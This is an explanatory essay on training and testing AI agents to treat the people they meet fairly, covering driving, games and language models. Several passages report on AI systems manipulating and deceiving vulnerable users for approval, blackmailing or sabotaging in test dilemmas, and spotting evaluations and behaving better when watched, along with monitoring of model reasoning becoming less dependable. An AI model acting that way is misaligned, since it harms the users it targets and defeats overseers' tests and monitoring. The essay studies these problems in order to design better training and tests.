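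Distelzweig and colleagues tested their self-play driver in 1,000 busy scenes with several kinds of traffic. It scored 59 out of 100 among other self-play drivers, 45 with the car-following program and 37 with replayed human drivers. They also built aggressive, normal and cautious simulated drivers that react to the agent. Including these drivers makes a better test than replay alone, but people may do things that none of these programs do.

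### Learning whom to manipulate

Recordings show an agent what people do, but not what they think of the agent. Developers of language models can ask users for this directly and train a model on their approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested this with simulated users who gave feedback such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

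Suppose 70% of users give an honest answer a thumbs-up, while a manipulative answer gets a thumbs-up from every vulnerable user but only 30% of the others.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Is honest with everybody | 70.0% |
| Manipulates everybody | 31.4% |
| Manipulates only the vulnerable 2% | 70.6% |

If the model manipulated every user, the result would be a disaster for the company, which would notice. Manipulating only the 2% of users who are vulnerable slightly raises the score the company watches. In a safety test that grades conversations with typical users, the model would be rated honest 98% of the time. If the company uses its own testers and none of them are vulnerable, the model will be rated honest every time.

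The same thing could happen on a road. Suppose 2% of drivers are so timid that they give up their turn whenever a car edges forward. A self-driving car that learned to recognize them would gain 2 points from each encounter with one, which would raise its average payoff by only 0.04. The company's figures would show the car respecting other drivers' turns in 98% of encounters, even though it took the turn of every timid driver it met. An average can hide this even if the measurements are perfect, so developers need to examine how the agent treats the people who are easiest to take advantage of. Those people may not match any category in the company's data.

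Williams and Carroll discuss two remedies for manipulation learned from user feedback. One is to continue the model's safety training alongside the feedback, but safety examples mostly resemble conversations with ordinary users, with whom the model already behaves well. The other is to have another language model filter out bad answers during training, but the filter removes only the manipulation it detects, so the model still earns reward for any that gets through. Removing the incentive would be safer, for example by not training on the approval of people whom the model can influence.

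### Teaching the reasons

Developers could instead teach a model why it should treat people well, and hope that it applies those reasons in situations nobody thought to include in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time.

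Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but this had surprisingly little effect. New examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning worked much better.

| Additional training | Rate of unethical actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with good reasons | about 3% |
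| Nearly three times as many examples with reasons | about 1% |

The most efficient training data looked nothing like the test. In it, a user faced a dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave. This data matched the best results from training on near copies of the test, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. It also did better on an automated audit of other kinds of misbehavior. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of unethical actions rose to 19%, which suggests that the quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal.

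Training on near copies of a test can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such examples. The model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Similarly, a company that trains a coding agent never to overwrite a file somebody has open might find that the agent still deletes the folder containing it.

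Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in their experiments the benefits of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model on documents portraying either aligned or misaligned AIs. The documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations similar to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In realistic tests of chat and agent behavior, the choice of documents made no substantial difference.

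The two companies used different models and different documents, and OpenAI doesn't rule out that other versions of the method would work better. Anthropic's documents explained a particular character in detail, which may have helped. But Kutasov and colleagues themselves warn that a model trained this way may memorize the constitution without internalizing it.

Teaching reasons therefore looks better than teaching correct answers alone, but developers can't assume the lesson will carry over to a new kind of person or task. The dilemmas in Kutasov and colleagues' tests were also about serious wrongdoing. Deciding whether to wait for a hesitant stranger is subtler, and a model could judge blackmail correctly but still push people too hard when negotiating.

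### What a training set for accommodation would need

The training set should prioritize erratic partners, because an agent that has practiced only with sensible ones will count on their cooperation. Sisask and colleagues found that 49% of collisions in training involved a car with very little concern about crashing, although such cars would appear in only about 19% of random pairs. How much the other car cared made little difference, so careful driving couldn't fully make up for a reckless partner. The set should include reckless people as well as those who freeze, change their minds or don't notice the agent, but not so many that the agent learns never to go. The agent also needs the option of approaching slowly, so that it can prepare for an unpredictable person without giving up its task.

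The reward should include a penalty for what the partner loses. Without one, human data may make an agent drive like a considerate person but give it no reason to be considerate in situations the data don't cover. For example, the heavy truck's owner loses only 5 in a crash. If the partner goes with probability q, the truck earns 3 − 8q by going and q by yielding, so it will go unless q is above a third. If the designer also penalizes the truck for the 100 that the partner loses in a crash, going earns 3 − 108q, and the truck will go only if q is below about 2.8%.

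The designer may not know what a stranger has to lose, so the designer should set the penalty for harming her near the top of the plausible range. Picking her loss at random for each encounter wouldn't make the truck more careful, because an agent that maximizes its average reward responds only to the average loss unless it can see signs of how much is at stake. The penalty should cover delays and frights as well as crashes, so the truck needs to practice with partners that react to it. A courtesy term like Sun and colleagues' could supply the formula.

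An agent trained only on cases where yielding is right will learn to yield every time. If the other driver waits at one merge in ten, an agent that always yields scores 0.9 on average and the other driver scores 2.7. An agent that watches first and goes when she waits scores 1.2, and she scores 2.8. It can learn to do this only if its training set includes standoffs, where both drivers wait. The set should also include cases where a pedestrian waves a car forward without noticing a cyclist behind her, and where a stranger's comment in a file tells a coding agent to abandon the fix its user asked for.

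The most useful training cases would come in pairs that differ in one fact. For example, the driver on the left might arrive first in one case and second in the other, or she might be watching the car in one and looking at her phone in the other. A language model can also learn from a written explanation of why that fact matters. A driving network that doesn't use language has to work it out from the rewards, so its designer needs many such pairs, with different roads, vehicles and people.

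## Can the treatment be tested?

A company that has trained an agent to treat strangers well still has to find out whether the training worked. Before release, it can test the agent on simulated people and then on volunteers. After release, it can monitor what happens to the people the agent meets, though by then a failure may already have hurt somebody.

### Building a stand-in for a person

Most testing starts with a human proxy because it can play thousands of games overnight. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four proxies for the card game Hanabi. They trained neural networks to imitate the players in 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from an online community.

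The imitations played badly in unfamiliar situations. Three mistakes end a Hanabi game with a score of zero. Playing with copies of themselves, the two-player imitations scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player ones in 66% and 76%. The researchers therefore trained the imitations further through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human moves, much as Bakhtin and colleagues had done for Diplomacy. After that, fewer than 0.4% of games ended in zero.

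A stronger player could play less like a human, so the researchers compared the proxies with human games that weren't used in training. The two-player proxies predicted the human's move 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the plain imitations. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did. This is decent evidence that they play like members of that community. But the community teaches its members a shared set of conventions, so the proxies may be a poor guide to casual players. Dizdarević and colleagues also hadn't yet had people play with the proxies, a test they call the ultimate validation.

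A developer who could practice with the proxies without limit might end up with an agent that suits only them. The researchers therefore keep the proxies on their own server. Developers get 3,079 human games to learn from, register their experiment in advance, and then get a single run of 1,000 test games. These are some of the first two-player results:

| Training method | Mean score | Median score |
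|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.0 | 22 |
| Best reply to an imitation of people | 19.4 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 14 |

Other-Play's median score looks respectable, but its mean is far lower. If both figures are right, the worse half of its games averaged less than 9 points. An agent like this is usually a good partner but sometimes a disastrous one, and a developer who looks only at a typical game could easily miss the disastrous ones.

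### Why agreement between training runs isn't enough

Cross-play between agents from separate training runs is a cheaper test, because it needs no human data. If two runs settle on opposite rules, a driver with fixed habits will clash with at least one of the agents. An agent that depends on a shared rule therefore has to pass this test before there is any point in trying it on people. (Two cars that always yield would also fail it, because each would wait for the other forever, yet a person could work with either. A developer should find out why a pair failed before blaming a private rule.)

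Agents can pass a cross-play test and still be bad partners for people. Other-Play agents do well in Hanabi cross-play, but they did badly with Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies. Separate runs can all arrive at a rule that people don't know or can't follow. For example, every run might learn that the faster car goes first. The cars could follow this rule because they measure speed to a fraction of a mile per hour, but a human driver can't see that the other car is going 0.2 mph faster.

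Another problem is that the agents in such tests often resemble the partners they trained with (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *ZSC-Eval*). The *ZSC-Eval* toolkit creates new test partners with preferences of their own, much like the partners Yu and colleagues used in training.

The toolkit then picks the partners that call for the most varied responses. Ten drivers might all behave differently but still require the car to wait, so a car that always waits would pass with every one. A smaller set that includes a driver who wants the car to go first would be a better test.

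It also scores the agent relative to another agent trained specially for the same partner, rather than by raw score. Suppose the best anyone can do is 40 points with a novice cook and 200 with an expert. Scoring 40 would then be the best achievable result with the novice, but only a fifth of the best with the expert.

| | Score with the novice | Score with the expert | Average score | Average share of the best possible |
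|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 180 | 100 | 70% |
| Agent B | 40 | 160 | 100 | 90% |

The average scores are the same, but agent A achieves only half of what it could with the novice. Averaging raw scores gives the expert more weight because an agent can win more points with an expert.

Wang and colleagues report that the toolkit's results were consistent with those from human players. However, they limit the number and strength of each partner's preferences to exclude unusual behavior. That makes sense for comparing training methods, but it may leave out people whom the agent can't predict.

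### Unit tests for odd partners

Programmers have long used unit tests, which check that a program gives the right result in one situation. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, wrote such tests for agents that play the cooking game Overcooked. They used only situations where a person could easily say what the agent should do.

| Situation | What the agent should do |
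|---|---|
| The partner stands still | Take over the partner's jobs |
| The partner moves at random | Take over the partner's jobs |
| The agent is in the partner's way | Move |
| The partner is blocking the onion supply | Use an onion from the counter |

The researchers ran each test 50 times with small changes to the starting positions, because a trained agent may react to details that shouldn't matter. None of their reinforcement learning agents passed more than 65% of the time. A hand-designed planner passed 95% of the time in tests of how it responded to its partner, excluding those that required remembering the partner's earlier actions.

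Developers can't rely on average reward alone to judge a change in training. When agents started their practice games from situations recorded in human play, they did better in the unit tests, but their average reward with 20 simulated partners stayed the same or fell. A developer looking only at that average would have rejected the change.

An average score can hide an agent's failure with odd partners when those partners are rare. Suppose one partner in a hundred freezes. An agent that scores 200 with everybody averages 200. An agent that scores 204 with ordinary partners and 0 with those who freeze averages about 202, so it looks better.

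Knott and colleagues also tried testing their agents with people, but people varied so much that learning anything about robustness would have required huge samples. Unit tests take far fewer resources, but they only cover situations that somebody thought of. They are also hard to write when several responses would be reasonable, and the researchers left those cases out. Many questions of accommodation are of this kind. If a driver hesitates at a merge, a self-driving car could reasonably wait another second or creep forward, and a fair test should accept either but fail a car that speeds through the gap.

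### What people notice

In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) tested agents with 25 people in Overcooked's ring-shaped kitchen. They had first trained practice partners with different conventions by rewarding each new partner for doing well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier partners.

A partner could earn this reward by cheating. It might put a plate in a strange place, wait to see whether the other cook picked it up, and ruin the game if the other cook didn't. To fix this, the researchers made some practice games switch to ordinary play with a copy, at a random moment and without notice. The partner could no longer tell when sabotage would be rewarded, so it cooperated throughout.

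The final agent learned from the whole set of partners. It scored 3.68 on average with people, compared with 2.08 for a plain self-play agent and 3.25 for an expert human partner. The lead over the expert was barely statistically significant. People also rated it best on every survey question. They complained that the weaker agents got in their way or "just stood around the onions and did nothing".

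Sarkar and colleagues then checked which conventions people had followed. Twenty of the 25 mostly followed the one that self-play had found, three followed another and two a third, but nobody stuck to one perfectly. Self-play did worst even though most people shared its convention, probably because it couldn't cope when they departed from that convention. It is also hard to tell from the average score how the agent treated the five people who followed the other conventions.

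A team's score doesn't always show which partner people prefer. Siu and colleagues (2021) found that people playing Hanabi preferred a rule-based partner to one that had learned the game, although they scored similarly with both. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes the same preference. It notes that designers build rule-based Hanabi agents to fit human conventions, which may be why people like them better.

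Questionnaires can measure how cooperative a partner seems more carefully than a single rating can. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used data from 409 people to develop scales for this. In one of its studies, 94 people each played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Having everyone play with every partner is a good design because some people rate everything highly.

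People's preferences are limited evidence, though. Williams and Carroll showed that a model trained on people's approval can learn to manipulate the few who are vulnerable to it. Someone who enjoys working with an agent may also not know what she has lost by doing so.

### Merging with a car that drivers can't read

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) argues that engineers mostly test self-driving cars on how well the car performs and neglect the people around it. It proposes measuring how safe the other driver feels, how she perceives the car's behavior, how much effort the encounter takes, and whether the merge succeeds.

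They tried this on a version of the planner that Sadigh and colleagues had designed to anticipate drivers' reactions. Twenty people drove in pairs in virtual reality. Each completed 40 trials, merging onto a highway in half and already driving on it in the rest. The researchers told the drivers they would meet only each other, but in half the trials the other vehicle was the automated car. Drivers pressed buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt, and a headset tracked their eyes.

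People spent significantly longer looking at the automated car than at a human driver, which suggests that it was harder to understand. They also felt safe less often after the merge. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colors behaved differently, without knowing that color marked the automated ones. One said that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Some drivers hurried to get ahead of the automated cars and others hung back, so the cars made people less predictable too.

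A conventional test might have missed this, because the difference in collision rates wasn't statistically significant (about 3% of merges with the automated car and 1% of merges between people). The researchers left collisions out of their analysis of how safe people felt, so the ratings probably understate the problem. But they also had to adapt the planner to their simulator and retune it, and the original might have driven better. Most participants were students and researchers at one technical university.

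The human pairs are the most useful part of the design. Merging can be stressful even when both drivers are human, so a low safety rating is hard to interpret until the tester knows how human drivers rate one another.

### Simulated drivers as a standard

The law also compares self-driving cars with people. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the safety of careful and competent human drivers as its standard, and the latest UN rules on automated driving have a similar one. To apply such a standard to a particular crash, an engineer has to work out when a careful and competent driver would have noticed the danger and what she would have done.

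Waymo does this with simulated drivers, including one it calls NIEON, for a "non-impaired" driver with "eyes on" the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used NIEON to replay situations from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In each simulation, another road user created the danger, and either Waymo's software or NIEON had to respond.

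| | Collisions avoided, out of 16 | Reduction in serious injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software | 12 | 93% |
| NIEON | 10 | 84% |

Waymo's software avoided two more of the 16 collisions than NIEON did. That difference is too small to show that either is better at avoiding collisions, although Waymo's software left a lower risk of serious injury in every case. NIEON is a demanding standard, because no real driver is always attentive. But the simulations began after the danger had arisen, so they couldn't show how often Waymo's cars get into such situations.

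In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a more advanced model called ReD (Reference Driver). NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, while ReD also determines whether to brake, swerve or do both, and can slow down in advance to avoid danger.

In the underlying model, described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), the simulated driver expects other cars to follow the rules of the road. If a car drifts out of its lane, she stops assuming that it will follow them and considers a wider range of things it might do next. Each moment that goes worse than she wanted adds to a running total of surprise, and when the total reaches a threshold, she makes a new plan. She also has some human limits, such as being unable to detect small differences in speed at long distances and taking 0.2 seconds to move her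 foot between the pedals.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behavior in two kinds of emergency, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it unchanged on a third, a car pulling out of a side road. This is a much better test than checking a model only against the data used to build it.

ReD is promising for judging how a car responds to somebody else's mistake, but it is less suited to judging what the car does to other people. In Schumann and colleagues' experiments, the other vehicle followed its course whatever the simulated driver did, so she could not frighten or delay anyone. Waymo says the approach could be extended to everyday interactions between road users. Until then, a car could match the reference driver in every emergency and still go first at every four-way stop when it was a timid driver's turn. A legal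 standard that covers only safety would not cover this either.

### How many uneventful encounters are enough

Suppose a car gets through n test merges without a crash. If the chance of a crash in each merge is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this less than 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the largest remaining value is

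p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there has been one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

| Failure rate to rule out | Encounters needed with no failures | Encounters needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

If the car doesn't yield in 3% of merges and 5% of the drivers it meets go regardless, it will crash about once in 667 merges. It still has a 22% chance of completing 1,000 test merges without a crash. A tester would need about 2,000 crash-free merges to rule out a crash rate that high.

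Even very large fleets can't rule out every rare failure. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August. A kind of failure that never happened in 200 million miles could still happen as often as once every 67 million miles. Those miles also came from many versions of the software, and a new version could introduce a failure that earlier ones didn't have.

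The formula assumes that the encounters are independent, but encounters with the same person aren't. Suppose 30 volunteers each merge with the car 100 times and nothing goes wrong. If those 3,000 merges were independent, they would suggest a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But the test included only 30 people, so it might have missed a habit that causes a crash every time, even if up to about 10% of the population could have it.

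A tester needs about 150 randomly chosen people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 2% of the population. A study with 25 people, like Sarkar and colleagues' kitchen test, has a 60% chance of including no one from that group.

Simulation can provide enough trials, but it can only test for failures that the simulated people can cause. For example, a million merges with a simulated driver who is always attentive won't reveal anything about merging with drivers who are looking at their phones.

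### Models that suspect a test

Language-model agents are also harder to test because they may detect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often detect tests too.

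A model won't necessarily behave differently when its situation looks like a test. But if it does, the tester sees only how it treats people in situations that look like tests. A coding agent might ask permission before every deletion in a test, then stop asking when a busy programmer uses it for real work. Sarkar and colleagues' sabotaging cooks had no concept of a test, yet they still learned to behave well with one sort of partner and badly with another.

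Suspicion also increases the number of tests needed. If a model suspects nothing in only 4% of cases, a tester who wants 3,000 such cases has to run about 75,000. Those 3,000 may also be unusual in some way, such as being very simple.

Testers could read the model's reasoning to see whether it behaved well only because it suspected a test, but this method is becoming less dependable. AISI found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

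More realistic tests should help, such as tests with real files, working tools and users who make typing mistakes. A developer can also apply Sarkar and colleagues' remedy to evaluation by mixing tests with ordinary work so that the model can't distinguish them. The best check is probably to compare test results with a random sample of real sessions, with users' permission. If the agent is more considerate in the tests than in real use, the developer can't trust the tests.

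### A test plan for the merge game

A tester should begin by dividing people according to what they require of the agent. For a self-driving car at a merge, the groups might be:

| The other driver | What the car should do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived first and goes | Wait | She has to brake, or loses her turn |
| Arrived first but hesitates | Give her time, then go slowly | The car goes at once, or never goes |
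| Arrived second but goes anyway | Let her in | A crash or near miss |
| Is looking at her phone | Leave enough room that she needn't react | She is safe only if she notices the car |
| Is towing a trailer | Leave a longer gap | She has to brake hard |
| Knows that the car usually yields | Stay safe, but go when she leaves room | The car never gets through |

For a coding agent, the groups could include an expert who gives very short instructions, a beginner who approves everything, and a colleague who is editing the same file but has given it no instructions.

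Each group needs its own sample. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in one group, the tester needs 3,000 encounters without a failure. With six groups, there is up to a 26% chance that at least one of the six conclusions is wrong. Raising the number to about 4,800 per group lowers that chance to 5%. Most of these encounters will have to be simulated, because it would take about 480,000 merges in ordinary traffic to get 4,800 with a group that makes up 1% of drivers.

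Tests with volunteers can then show whether the simulated people were realistic. The tester should record the simulation's predictions for each group before any volunteer takes part. The volunteers should belong to the groups being simulated, because an able-bodied student in a borrowed wheelchair won't move like someone who has used one for years.

The tester should score the other driver's losses separately from the car's gains. If the two are added together, a car that saves its passenger ten seconds but delays the other driver by nine still gets a positive score. A fair baseline is how the other driver would have fared in the same situation with a careful human driver, which a study can measure by pairing volunteers with each other, as Scarì and colleagues did. Her losses should include delay, hard braking and how unsafe she felt. Crashes should be listed separately so that saved time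 cannot offset them.

Whether an agent passes should depend on how it treats the group that fares worst. Suppose one car delays 95% of people by half a second and the other 5% by 20 seconds, while another delays everybody by 2 seconds. The first car has the lower average, about 1.5 seconds, but it treats a few people very badly. An average can also hide which partner is better for a particular group. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two Hanabi agents beat human experts overall at playing with strangers, but the experts did better when their partner was another expert. The groups were small, so the paper describes this only as a trend. When a group does badly in a small sample, the tester should repeat the test with new people to see whether the result was due to chance.

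Volunteers should also meet the agent repeatedly, perhaps 30 times over several days and again a month later. In Sagheb and colleagues' experiments, people changed how they treated an assertive car within 12 meetings, so a single encounter can't show whether people will learn to exploit the agent or work around it. The tester should compare the first few meetings with the last few, and ask some volunteers to try to exploit the agent.

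If the agent passes, the company can release it gradually and keep measuring the same things. Crash reports alone won't be enough. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but the researchers had to judge each incident from a written description, which they say is unsustainable as fleets grow. A car's own sensors could record how often other drivers brake hard or give up their turn because of the car, and an outside body could check a sample. After each software update, the company should rerun every unit test, along with a new test for each failure found on the road. If one group fares worse in real traffic than the tests predicted, the car should wait for people in that group until the company finds out why.
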